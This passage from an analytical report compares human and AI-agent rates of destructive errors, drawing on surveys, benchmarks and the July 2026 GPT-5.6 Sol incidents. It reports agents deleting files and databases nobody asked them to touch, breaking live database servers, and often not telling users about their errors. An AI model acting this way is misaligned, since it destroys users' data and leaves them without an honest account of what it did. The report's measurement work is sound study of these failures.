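These accounts are good evidence of how people come to delete or shut down the wrong thing, but little evidence of how often it happens, because neither gives the total number of times people did the same operation. GitLab's engineers wiped a database directory twice that evening and got it wrong once, which is too small a sample for estimating an error rate. AWS had relied on removing and replacing servers since S3 began, but it doesn't report how many times staff had run the command without trouble.

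The accidents that companies explain in public are also unusual. On its *Post-Event Summaries* page, AWS promises a public account when an issue has broad and significant customer impact. A typing error that removed three extra servers would not qualify. A company might also apply a different threshold for publishing an agent's errors than an employee's.

### Asking people whether they have deleted something

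These surveys do have a denominator, the number of people who answered, but many come from companies that sell protection against data loss.

The Harris Poll, a polling firm, questioned 2,068 American adults online for *The 2022 Backup Survey* (2022) by Backblaze, a backup company. Among the 1,861 who owned a computer, 67% said they had accidentally deleted something and 54% said they had lost data. The published results give no time limit for either answer, and "something" could be an important file or a trivial one. Backblaze puts the sampling error at 2.8 percentage points, which is much smaller than the uncertainty about what people had in mind.

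Veritas' *New Research Shows Human Error, Embarrassment and Ransomware Combine* (2021) reports on a larger survey, of 11,500 office workers in nine countries. Veritas also sells backup products, and it argues in this press release that cloud storage alone doesn't keep data safe. According to Veritas, 56% of the workers had accidentally deleted files in the cloud, as many as 20% did so several times a week, and 52% had accidentally deleted a file and never got it back. If these figures are right, more than nine in ten of the people who had accidentally deleted a file had lost at least one for good. Yet where somebody discovered the accident, only 20% of respondents said that the data was unrecoverable. Both could be true if people delete files so often that nearly everyone eventually loses one, but I suspect that respondents understood the questions in different ways.

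In the Veritas survey, about 35% of workers said they had lied to cover up an accidental deletion in a shared drive, and 43% said no one had noticed their error. Shame was a more common reason for keeping quiet than fear of the consequences. An employer's incident records will therefore miss many human errors, even when the people who made them remember them.

According to TechRound, a 2025 survey for Western Digital, which makes disk drives, covered over 6,000 people in ten countries, and 63% of them had lost data. TechSpot reports this as a single figure for device failures, accidental deletions and cyberattacks combined, so it doesn't show how many people lost data by deleting it accidentally.

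The best survey is an academic one, *Achieving Resilience*, for which Wunder, Wash and colleagues (2025) questioned 1,423 people in the US, the UK and Germany about the devices they use for personal purposes. The samples roughly matched the population in age and gender, but had too few older Germans. Of the respondents, 656 (46%) said they had at some point lost data and wanted to recover it, and each described the incident they remembered best. In 86 of these incidents (13.1%), the person had deleted files by accident. Far more people described devices that wouldn't start or files they could no longer open.

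This question is much stricter than Backblaze's. Someone who deletes a file by mistake and immediately restores it from the recycle bin has accidentally deleted something, but may not think of this as losing data. The 86 also exclude people who had accidentally deleted files but remembered a broken laptop better.

### Counting restores

Backup systems record when someone asks for a file back, without relying on anyone's memory. In another Harris Poll for Backblaze, from 2024, 39% of IT decision-makers said their organizations restore data from backups at least once a month. The most common reported reason was a request for archived or deleted data, at 62%. But someone who asks for an archived file may have deleted it deliberately and later changed their mind.

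Keepit's *Annual Data Report 2026* (2026) draws on the company's logs of millions of backup and restore operations and finds that 90% of restores are downloads of a single file. Keepit, which sells backups for cloud software, concludes that simple data losses are the most common kind. That seems plausible, but the figure is a share of restores, so it doesn't show how often the average employee needs one.

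Even a count of restores per employee would be hard to interpret, because it would include tests, corrupted files and changes of mind, and leave out files that people recovered from the recycle bin, rewrote from memory or never missed. Restore logs are still a promising source, because they already exist on a large scale. Amvrosiadis and Bhadkamkar, in *Identifying Trends in Enterprise Data Protection Systems*, analysed over a million weekly reports from 40,000 installations of one commercial backup product, or about half a year of reports per installation. Bhadkamkar worked for Symantec, which made the product. They studied why backup systems often miss their goals, but similar data could also help show how often people delete the wrong file.

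### Why a share of causes is not a rate

The most quoted statistics about human error are percentages of outages or breaches, which have the same flaw as the human share of accidents in the previous section. If human errors cause h losses a year and everything else causes m, then

share = h / (h + m)

The human share of data losses stays the same if human-caused losses and losses from other causes both double. If a company with one human-caused loss and one hardware failure a year cuts hardware failures to one every ten years, its human share rises from 50% to 91%.

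The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres and advises the people who run them, has published figures that move in opposite directions like this. In its latest report, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026), in *Annual outage analysis 2026*, write that human error has historically played some part in between two-thirds and four-fifths of major outages. In the 2026 survey, 92% of 220 respondents said it had contributed to theirs. Someone who saw only these numbers might think that data centre staff were getting worse. But the share of operators with an impactful outage in the previous three years fell from 74% in 2020 to 50% in 2025. (These figures come from two different surveys, so they can't be combined exactly.)

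The 92% also depends on a broad definition. Respondents split almost evenly among calling human error a minor, a moderate and a major contributor, so only about three in ten called it major. Donnellan and colleagues point out that a faulty update may reflect a software defect, a wrong change or a failed test, and that a person may have been responsible for missing the defect. Uptime therefore generally treats human error as a contributing factor rather than a root cause. Under this definition, an outage that an agent triggers could also count as human error, because a person gave the agent its permissions. Amazon, for example, attributed the Kiro outage to a misconfigured role.

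Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual report on data breaches, counts 1,757 incidents as "miscellaneous errors". Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security services, collects the cases from contributing organizations and public sources. The most common errors are sending data to the wrong recipient, leaving a data store open to the internet and losing data or devices. Data reached someone it shouldn't have in 1,750 of the incidents. Wrongly deleting a file usually discloses nothing, so a breach report is a poor source on wrong deletions. The report lists developers, system administrators and ordinary users among those who most often make the errors it covers.

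According to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), errors made up 25% of breaches in the 2024 edition, 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026. Over the same editions, the share of breaches from "system intrusion", meaning more complex attacks, rose from 36% to 61%. Yet the full report says that errors caused breaches slightly more often than in the previous year. The number of error breaches probably rose a little while the number of attacks rose much faster, so the falling share doesn't mean that employees became more careful.

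Multiplying a cause's share of losses by the overall rate of losses gives the rate for that cause. The 13.1% in the survey by Wunder and colleagues is therefore more useful than Uptime's 92%, because the survey also reports that 46% of people had lost data. For about 6% of people (13.1% of 46%), the best-remembered loss was an accidental deletion.

### From a survey answer to a yearly rate

If accidental deletions happen to each person at a steady average rate of λ a year, the Poisson formula gives a probability of e^(−λT) that a person has none in T years. The share of people with at least one is therefore P = 1 − e^(−λT), and solving for λ gives

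yearly rate = −ln(1 − P) / T

Suppose 50% of people say they have deleted important data by accident in the past ten years. The rate is (ln 2)/10, or about 0.069 deletions per person per year. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 3.5 deletions per 100,000 hours.

Nearly 40% of organizations had suffered a major outage caused by human error in the past three years, according to McMorrow Reports' *Uptime's 7th annual data center outage analysis shows improvement but new risks*, which covers Uptime's 2025 report. Because the figure covers a fixed period, it converts to a rate of about 0.17 outages a year per organization, or one every six years. Calculating a rate per hour of work also requires the number of people who could have caused the outage. The rate would be 0.04 outages per 100,000 hours with 200 such people, or 0.4 with 20. Most of these outages probably involved no deletion.

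The surveys of individuals have the opposite problem, since they count people but set no time limit. The table assumes that respondents were thinking of the last ten years and spent 2,000 hours a year at a computer.

| Survey and answer | P | Rate per year | Per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wunder and colleagues: best-remembered loss was an accidental deletion | 6% | 0.006 | 0.3 |
| Veritas: ever deleted cloud files by accident | 56% | 0.082 | 4.1 |
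| Backblaze: ever deleted something by accident | 67% | 0.111 | 5.5 |

This gives a low estimate of 0.3 and a high estimate of 5.5 accidental deletions per 100,000 hours, or between one every 160 working years and one every nine. Both rates would double if people were thinking of the last five years, and halve if they were thinking of the last twenty.

The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The higher one includes deletions that people reversed at once, so it is closer to an error rate. The lower one, 0.3, is closer to a harm rate because it covers only deletions that people experienced as a loss, though some of them later recovered the data. An agent's raw count of wrong deletions should therefore not be compared with the lower estimate.

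### How far off the estimates could be

The most serious weakness is that a yes-or-no question can't distinguish a person who has deleted one file by accident from a person who does it every week. In the Veritas survey, if 20% of all workers delete files by accident at least twice a week, the average is at least 20 deletions per worker per year, or 1,000 per 100,000 hours, whereas the 56% from the same survey converts to 4.1 per 100,000 hours. Most of those 1,000 deletions are presumably trivial, if they happen at all, but the high estimate isn't an upper limit on accidental deletions of every kind.

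The formula also assumes that everyone has the same rate. One can test this assumption, because Wunder and colleagues asked people how many times they had lost data. If losses from all causes followed a single Poisson distribution in which 46% of people had at least one, the numbers would look like this:

| Losses, among people with at least one | Predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| One | 72% | 49% |
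| Two | 22% | 28% |
| Three or more | 5% | 23% |

Some people clearly lose data much more often than others, so the formula underestimates the average. If we count "three or more" as exactly three, the reported numbers give an average of 0.80 losses per person, while the formula gives 0.62. The correction is at least 30%, which is small compared with the other problems. The variation also makes "a person" a vague baseline, because a careful colleague and an accident-prone one may have very different rates.

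Forgetting lowers the estimates further. If losses were evenly spread over ten years and people recalled them equally well, about 10% of the best-remembered incidents would date from the last year, but 19% did. Applying the 13.1% to those recent incidents suggests that about 16 of the 1,423 people had a memorable accidental deletion in the last year, or 0.6 per 100,000 hours, twice the low estimate. The estimates also leave out deletions that people never noticed, and the Veritas findings on lying suggest that some people don't admit to deleting data, at least to an employer.

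Surveys of workers also miss people who have left the job. If a company dismisses an administrator for wiping a production database, a later survey of its administrators will underestimate how often people in that job make such errors. The size of this effect depends on how often companies dismiss people for such mistakes. GitLab didn't blame the engineer in its postmortem, and it decided to leave engineers' names out of future incident documents.

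Other biases push the estimates up. Trivial deletions inflate the Backblaze and Veritas figures, and both companies benefit from numbers that make data loss look common.

The number of hours is also a guess. Wunder and colleagues asked about devices for personal use, and someone who spends 1,000 hours a year on them would have twice the hourly rate in the table. More importantly, most hours at a computer involve no deletions worth worrying about. A system administrator who clears directories all day has far more chances to delete the wrong data than an accountant who mostly edits documents. This may partly explain why the HEART example in the previous section, with one bad clean-up about every three weeks, implies a rate more than a hundred times the high estimate here.

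These figures are rough estimates for ordinary computer users. They don't measure how often an engineer with administrator rights deletes the wrong directory, which is the human rate most relevant to an agent with shell access.

### A study that would measure it

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often people delete the wrong data per command or per hour of work. The surveys count people, the restore figures count restores, and the outage and breach reports count incidents, but none of them counts correct deletions.

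A log study could measure how often people delete the wrong data. Several organizations would install software that records every command that deletes or overwrites files or database records, along with the server, the path and whether a person or a program ran it. The software would take a snapshot just before each deletion so that researchers could see what was lost and participants could restore it. The study would also record hours of active work, permissions, backups and any review before the command, because the baseline would apply only under those conditions.

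Telling wrong deletions from right ones is the difficult part, because the command looks the same in both cases, as it did on db1 and db2. People sometimes show that they regret a deletion, for example by interrupting the command, restoring the file, recreating it under the same name or calling the help desk. Researchers would ask about each of these deletions within a day or two, before people forget, and promise not to tell the employer. They would also have to ask about a random sample of deletions with no such signs, because some errors go unnoticed.

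The result could depend mostly on this random sample. Suppose (with invented numbers) that people run 100,000 deletion commands, that 200 of them are followed by signs of regret, and that 60 of those 200 are mistakes. Researchers then check 1,000 of the remaining 99,800 at random and find one more mistake. Scaling up from that one case gives about 100 unnoticed mistakes, for a total of 160, or 1.6 per 1,000 deletions. But by the Poisson table in the first section, observing one event is compatible with an expected count anywhere from 0.03 to 5.57. The total could therefore be anywhere from about 60 to over 600, and the researchers would need to check many more than 1,000 ordinary deletions to narrow that range.

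For each confirmed mistake, the study would record whether the action was wrong or unrequested, how much data it affected and whether the person recovered the data without the study's snapshots. Counting recoveries from those snapshots would make the harm rate reflect much better backups than people normally have.

The study would have to be large. Thirty mistakes would be enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a factor of 1.5. Observing that many would take about 270 people working for a year at the high estimate of 5.5 mistakes per 100,000 hours, or about 5,000 people at the low estimate of 0.3. Engineers who delete files all day would probably make thirty mistakes much sooner, and they are the people whose work agents are taking over. If the same software logged the deletions that agents ran on those servers, the study could measure mistakes per deletion for both people and agents,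 using the same definition of a mistake.

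## Controlled tests of agents and people on computer tasks

In a controlled test, the tester chooses the tasks, gives every attempt the same files and permissions, and knows how many attempts there were. This makes mistakes easier to count than in a log study, where researchers have to find them among ordinary work. Testers could count errors this way for both people and agents, but so far they have mostly counted them for agents. For people, they have measured how long a task takes.

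### How testers make a human baseline

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, recruits skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and records how long they take to finish a task. It calls these people baseliners. An agent then attempts the same task, usually eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results to find the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. In March, METR (2026) described a suite of about 230 tasks in about 80 families, some with observed human times and others with estimated ones.

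The choice of people affects the result. Top engineers, such as the staff of AI companies, would be faster than the baseliners, and METR thinks that different conventions for human times could change a time horizon by more than a factor of 1.25. Many of the tasks are also isolated and need no prior knowledge of a codebase. This makes the test fair to an agent that starts without such knowledge, but it removes an advantage that employees can have when deleting files. Someone who has worked on a server for years may know that a folder is in use even though it looks unused.

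An agent's error rate also depends on its tools. OSWorld is a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer from images of the screen. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), in March 2025 the best models had a time horizon about 50 times shorter on computer-use tasks like these than in other domains. One suggested reason was poor tooling, since OSWorld's designers had attributed 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. The March 2025 result is out of date, but a similar problem can affect any comparison between agents and people. An agent that understands a task but misses the button performs worse than a person with a mouse, even though it may be just as good at deciding what to click.

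Estimates of how long tasks take people can be wrong. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, built a benchmark of 480 office tasks for investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. They asked experts who had not written or reviewed the tasks to do 96 of them from scratch. The task writers had estimated an average of 1.70 hours, but the experts took 1.37, so the estimates were about a quarter too long. This test also found minor problems in 10% of the tasks. That is another reason to have people try the tasks, since an agent can otherwise fail because the answer key is wrong.

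To judge a human baseline, readers need to know how the testers made it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for reporting the number of people, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the AI's. It also calls for reports with no human baseline to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. These recommendations apply equally well to computer work. Reports on tests of destructive errors should also state whether people could ask a colleague, whether they had backups and how the testers paid them.

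### People who fail or give up

People often fail these tests. In METR's original suite, from 2025, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at the longer tasks and 236 of 249 attempts (95%) at the shortest. METR left failed attempts out of its time estimates because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

Leaving out failed attempts usually makes people look faster than they are. Suppose ten people try a task, five finish in two hours each, and five give up after four hours each. The average successful attempt took two hours, but the group spent 30 hours in total, or six hours for each success. Calling this a two-hour task also lowers the agent's time horizon, because an agent that completes it gets credit for two hours of human work instead of six.

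The 51% isn't a fair human success rate either. METR was trying to measure finishing times, not how often people succeed. Baseliners could earn bonuses for speed, and they commonly abandoned a task that was going to take too long and tried for a bonus on another one. Fitting METR's curve to their attempts would give these professionals a time horizon of about an hour, which METR's own researchers don't really believe. The same people might have had a very different success rate under a different pay scheme.

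Dropping people's failed attempts would be even worse when measuring destructive errors. Somebody who wipes the working directory halfway through a task will probably not finish it. If the testers keep only people's successful attempts, they will miss that error but still count all of the agent's failures.

Some testers set a standard for acceptable work instead of measuring people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six recent models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. This result is useful to an employer, but the standard isn't a human baseline in the sense used here, because employees sometimes fall short of it too. An agent's error rate should be compared with a measured error rate for people.

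### Average success and repeated success

An agent that succeeds in 90% of its attempts sounds reliable, but a user who runs it every day wants to know how often it will get through a whole series without failing. Testers call this pass^k, the probability that all k repeated attempts at a task succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass^k = p^k

With p = 0.9 and k = 8, the probability that every trial succeeds is 0.9^8, or about 0.43, so more than half of eight-trial series contain at least one failure.

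The similarly named measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or 1 − (1 − p)^k. For the same agent and eight attempts, it is 99.999999%. This measure may be useful to someone who can check all eight answers and keep the best one. It is not useful for judging the risk of deletions, because seven successful runs don't restore what the eighth wrongly deleted.

The average also doesn't show which tasks the agent fails. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at every task, while another always succeeds at 90% of tasks and always fails the rest. Both average 90%, but pass^8 is 43% for the first and 90% for the second. The second agent is easier to work with because its user can learn which tasks not to give it.

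Real agents are somewhere in between. In APEX-Agents, eight agents each attempted every task eight times. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of its attempts. If it had the same 24% chance on every task, it would pass all eight attempts about once in 90,000 tasks, but it did so on 13.4% of the 480 tasks, or about 64. It failed every attempt on about 304 tasks and passed only some attempts on the other 112. On those 112, a user can't tell from one good result whether the next will be good.

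Newer models are also inconsistent. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes a test called ShellBench. Agents attempted personal tasks, such as dealing with emails, calendars and bills, three times each under identical conditions. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. Across all models, 15.7% of attempts broke at least one safety requirement, as did about 10% of the attempts that otherwise produced the right result. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3% of the time. The agent framework, the software surrounding the model, also made a large difference. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in one framework and 38.1% in another.

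Pass^8 is hard to measure for people because someone who has done a task once remembers it, so their second attempt isn't a repeat in the way a fresh agent run is. Giving the task to eight people avoids this problem, but the result then depends on how much people differ as well as on how consistent each of them is. The closest substitute may be to give one person many similar tasks and give the agent the same series.

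### Measuring reliability apart from success

Rabanser and colleagues developed twelve metrics to measure aspects of reliability that a success rate leaves out. The metrics cover four dimensions of reliability taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | How alike repeated runs are | Outcome; types of action; order of actions; resources used |
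| Robustness | How well the agent copes with changed conditions | Tool faults; changed data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | How well stated confidence matches results | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a constraint, and how badly | Compliance; severity of harm |

Calibration measures whether an agent that is 80% confident succeeds 80% of the time, and discrimination measures whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The Brier score combines the two.

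Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36 on that task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because the metric measures only how repeatable the outcome is. A small number of runs inflates the score slightly. With five runs, an agent with a 50% chance of success will score 0.2 on average, although its true value is 0.

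Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. τ-bench had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them. Each agent did every task five times. It also did the tasks with five rewordings of the instructions, with changed data formats, and with tools that failed at random 20% of the time.

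Over those 24 months, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on other attempts. They tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Most coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to attempt a task.

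The results on safety were better. The most recent models broke constraints much less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. But a language model judged the violations, and 26 tasks are too few to learn much about an error that occurs once in a thousand.

All 15 subjects were models, so there is no human score to compare them with. Some of the metrics would be easy to apply to people. For example, testers could give a customer service worker the same request in different words a month apart, and ask each time how confident the worker was. People might do badly at this too, and until someone tests them, we can't tell from the agents' inconsistency whether they are less consistent than the people they might replace.

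### Deletions nobody asked for

Vidgen and colleagues also counted how often agents in APEX-Agents deleted something without being asked to. Each task takes place in a simulated project with an average of about 166 files, plus email, chat and other office software. Eight agents each attempted all 480 tasks eight times, for a total of 30,720 runs. Of these, 36 (0.12%) contained a deletion.

| Agent | Average success | Pass^8 | Deletions | Per 1,000 runs |
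|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 11.0% | 21 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 15.2% | 4.7% | 6 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 13.4% | 5 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 6.5% | 2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7% | 1.2% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 8.8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 7.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.0% | 0.3% | 0 | 0 |

Vidgen and colleagues describe the 21 as files that GPT-5.2 deleted, but the counts are probably of runs, because they add up to 36, the number of runs with a deletion.

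GPT-5.2 was one of the two most successful agents and deleted files in 21 runs, far more than any other agent. Neither its predecessor, GPT-5, nor Kimi K2 Thinking, the least successful agent, deleted any. These are too few agents to establish a trend, but the results are consistent with the view that overeagerness is separate from capability.

At a rate of 5.5 per 1,000 runs, a user who started 100 runs would have a 42% chance of at least one deletion if runs were independent.

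For the three agents with no deletions, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/3,840, or about 1 in 1,280 runs. This bound is too low, because the eight runs of each task are not independent. An agent that deletes nothing on its first run of a task will probably delete nothing on the next seven. If we treat each task as a single trial, the bound is 3/480, or 1 in 160. And since the 480 tasks share 33 simulated projects, with the same files in every task from a project, one could argue for 3/33, or about 9%. The right figure depends on how strongly the runs resemble one another. If the bound is 1 in 160, the absence of deletions doesn't quite rule out a true rate as high as the one observed for GPT-5.2.

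The same problem affects the 21 cases. If they came from 21 different tasks, GPT-5.2 has a general tendency to delete, but if it got three tasks wrong seven times each, it has a specific fault that might never appear in other people's work.

The count is also an imperfect measure of destructive actions. It may include an agent deleting a draft it had written a minute earlier, which no user would miss, but it would leave out an agent overwriting a spreadsheet with wrong numbers. The agents' instructions said they could not ask for help or clarification. In an office, a junior analyst who isn't sure whether a file matters would normally ask someone.

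All eight of these agents are older than the leading models in the tests below, so their deletion rates are weak evidence about the best current models. The method is still useful because the software that compares a project's files before and after an agent's run could do the same for a person's work.

### A test on live databases

PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (November 2026) describes a test in which models change running databases. PostgresAI sells software and services for Postgres, the database that GitLab used. Each test system had a primary server and a copy, and other programs used the database at the same time.

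A correct command can still cause an outage, and a test on a small, idle database would miss the problem in each of these three examples. In the first, a command that adds a rule to a table needs to lock the table, so it waits for a slow report that is already reading from it, and every later query on that table waits behind the command. In the second, someone deletes an index (a structure that speeds up searches) because it looks unused on the primary database, but the replica (a copy of that database) relies on it for an important query. In the third, deleting a table takes milliseconds on a test database with 128 rows, but deleting a 5.1-terabyte table in production can stall the replica.

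Acting alone, the models caused 13 harms. PostgresAI classed the other 378 changes as safe or left them unclassified, so about 3.3% of the 391 changes caused harm. The harms were not entirely independent, because three came from one model on one task, but treating them as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.8% to 5.7%. That model, Claude Fable 5.2, tied for the top score. It violated an unstated rule against restarting the database in all five of its attempts at the task. In three attempts it broke a live primary, and in the other two a threshold it had set for itself stopped the change in rehearsal.

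This 3.3% isn't the rate at which agents break databases in ordinary use, because the test concentrates on operations with hidden traps, and most changes to a database have none. The harms also include outages and slow queries, from which a company can recover without losing any data. If some of the unclassified changes did damage, the true figure for the test is higher.

PostgresAI used the results to argue for dividing the work between two models and a conventional program. The first model proposes a change but cannot touch the production database. The program runs the change on a copy, and applies it to production only after the second model has reviewed the evidence from that run. In a replay of the same changes, this arrangement blocked 12 of the 13 harmful ones and let through 377 of the other 378. That left one harmful change in 391, which lowered the rate from 3.3% to about 0.3%.

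That is a large improvement for the same proposed changes, and it shows why the error rate should be treated as a property of the agent system. But PostgresAI sells tools for this kind of work, and it tested the arrangement on results it already had. Even if the 13 harms were independent, blocking 12 of them is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 64%. The reviewing model can also make things worse. One reviewer approved a dangerous change because the change had run quickly on a small table, and another blocked almost everything.

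### Whether agents repair their own errors

A harm rate also depends on what happens after an error. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested this in *SecondChance* by starting agents from a point where something had already gone wrong.

They let ten openly available models attempt tasks involving customer service, personal apps and other software tools, and then looked for changes that the task didn't call for, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line. From these they selected 129 errors and saved the exact state of the system just after each one. They then had 12 models continue from these saved points, usually from an error that a different model had made. Each model did so under four conditions:

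1. It got no help.
2. It got a notice that an earlier action had been an error.
3. It also learned which action that was.
4. It got a description of the error and guidance on repairing it.

The result was 5,760 continuations. A recovery counted as complete only if the agent corrected the error, left other protected data alone and finished the original task. In the main customer service tasks, the agent also had to tell the user about the error.

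Without help, the models corrected 2% of the errors. A notice made almost no difference, and neither did the location of the error. Repair guidance raised the figure to 11%, although only 5% were complete recoveries. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, did much better. It corrected 21% of errors and completed 16% of recoveries without help, and 43% and 27% with guidance. (It did not run the personal app tasks, on which the other models did poorly.)

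These averages include some errors that nobody could have fixed. Before the test, Dokme and colleagues demonstrated a fix for 57 of the 129 errors, proved that 15 were impossible to fix, and couldn't determine whether the other 57 were fixable. For errors with a known fix in the customer service and software tool tasks, the best model completed 54% of recoveries when given guidance.

Deleted data was especially hard to get back. In the personal app tasks, models with repair guidance restored a deleted record in only 2 of 60 runs, even though a way to restore it existed. Dokme and colleagues also traced 30 runs step by step to find when an error became permanent. In the nine cases where they could identify the exact moment, the error was permanent as soon as the model took the wrong action. Only a check before the action could have prevented the damage in those cases.

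Agents also often didn't tell the user about an error. In the main customer service tasks, GPT-6.1-sol told the user in 74% of its runs without repair guidance, and no other model did so in more than 6%. People keep quiet about errors too, but the Veritas survey reports the share of workers who had ever lied about a deletion, which can't be compared with a share of runs.

A test that checks only whether the task is finished would miss much of this. In the personal app tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment.

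Multiplying an agent's error rate by the share of errors left uncorrected in this test would not give a valid harm rate, because Dokme and colleagues chose errors that were varied and left something to repair. They say the set doesn't show how often agents make errors. No people took part, so the test also doesn't show whether a person would have noticed the wrong phone line. GitLab's engineer noticed his error almost at once, but that is only one case.

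### What a test with people would need

None of the results above gives a human rate of destructive errors on the tasks the agents did, though two of the tests come fairly close. EDB (2026), another company that sells Postgres software, gave a skilled database administrator and an agent-based workflow the same incident, in which slow queries were delaying purchases because a table lacked an index. The fix was to add the index, which deletes nothing, so there was little opportunity for a destructive error, and a single incident can't produce a rate.

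In APEX-Agents, experts did 96 of the tasks given to the agents. Vidgen and colleagues report how long the experts took, but not how often they passed or whether they deleted anything. Even if the experts had deleted nothing, 96 tasks would be too few to show that they delete less often than the agents, because the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on their deletion rate, nearly six times the highest rate of any agent.

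To match one agent's 3,840 runs at 1.37 hours each, people would have to work for about 5,260 hours, or more than two and a half years for one person. That would probably be too little to measure how often people delete data by accident. At 5.5 accidental deletions per 100,000 hours, the high estimate from the surveys of data loss, they would be expected to make about 0.3 deletions in that time, and would most likely make none.

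A test with riskier tasks would need far fewer people. Suppose database engineers made 391 changes under PGAIBench's conditions and caused three harms, compared with the models' 13. If the harms were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. With five harms, the chance would be about 10%, which is weaker but still informative evidence. The engineers should work alone, as the models did, and the testers should include changes made by engineers who gave up.

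The engineers might still behave differently than they do at work. They might be less careful because they know the database is a copy, or more careful because they know the testers are looking for mistakes. The result might also apply only to difficult tasks. Even if agents cause four times as many harms as engineers on changes with hidden traps, the ratio could be quite different for the simple changes that make up most of the work.

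## The GPT-5.6 Sol file deletions of July 2026

GPT-5.6 Sol is a rare case in which controlled tests and reports from ordinary use cover the same model at the same time. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July 2026, along with a system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) that included measurements of destructive behaviour. Within a week, three developers said publicly that the model had deleted their data.

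### The three reports

Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, wrote the post with 4.5 million views. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026), he lost his files on 10 July, the day after the release. He was using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in Ultra mode, which lets the model start sub-agents to do parts of the work. During a clean-up, a sub-agent reportedly confused the location of his home directory with another path and ran `rm -rf`, a command to delete everything in the directory. By the time Shumer stopped it, the command had deleted most of his files. `rm -rf` deletes files permanently instead of moving them to the Trash (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*).

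On 13 July the developer Bruno Lemos wrote that Sol had deleted his whole production database. He posted a screenshot in which the model wrote that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Integration tests check that the parts of a program work together. They often empty the database tables first so that every test starts from the same state, which is harmless on a test database but deletes live data on a production one.

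Joey Kudish, another developer, said Sol finished his task correctly and then began a clean-up he hadn't asked for. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to a sub-agent, which started deleting files from his home directory. He had backups and recovered.

By the first section's definitions, Shumer's case looks like a wrong action, because the agent was clearing up and targeted the wrong directory. Kudish's clean-up was unrequested and also had the wrong target. According to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), the tests that emptied Lemos's database were unrequested too. Kudish's case counts fully towards an error rate but hardly at all towards a harm rate, because he got his files back.

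The Indian Express (2026) reported that several other users on X and Reddit had made similar complaints, but that it was too early to know how widespread the problem was. It also said there was no statistically reliable evidence that the model was at fault, because many other things affect how an AI system behaves.

Lemos wrote that this had never happened to him with any other model, but his experience can't rule out a low rate of deletions with earlier models. If he had run 1,000 sessions with them and lost nothing, the rule of three would still allow a rate of up to 3 in 1,000. Codex had also deleted files before Sol existed. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a student using GPT-5.4 says he lost 700 GB when he asked Codex to remove unnecessary files from a project folder and it began deleting the whole C: drive instead.

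### OpenAI's explanation and the August fix

On 16 July Willison (2026), a developer who blogs about AI, quoted Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team. Sottiaux said OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions. The deletions most commonly happened when the user had turned on full access and was running Codex without a sandbox or auto review, a feature that checks for high-risk actions and rejects them. The model then tried to redefine the HOME variable to point to a temporary directory, and deleted the real home directory by mistake.

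On a Mac or Linux machine, HOME holds the path of the user's home directory, where most of their personal files are. Programs use it to decide where to keep their settings. A developer who wants to try a program without disturbing the real settings can point HOME at an empty temporary folder, run the program and then delete the folder. But the temporary value may apply to only one command or shell session. After that, HOME goes back to its usual value, and a command to delete whatever it points to will delete the user's own files. Sottiaux's short statement doesn't go into this much detail, but the error he describes can happen this way.

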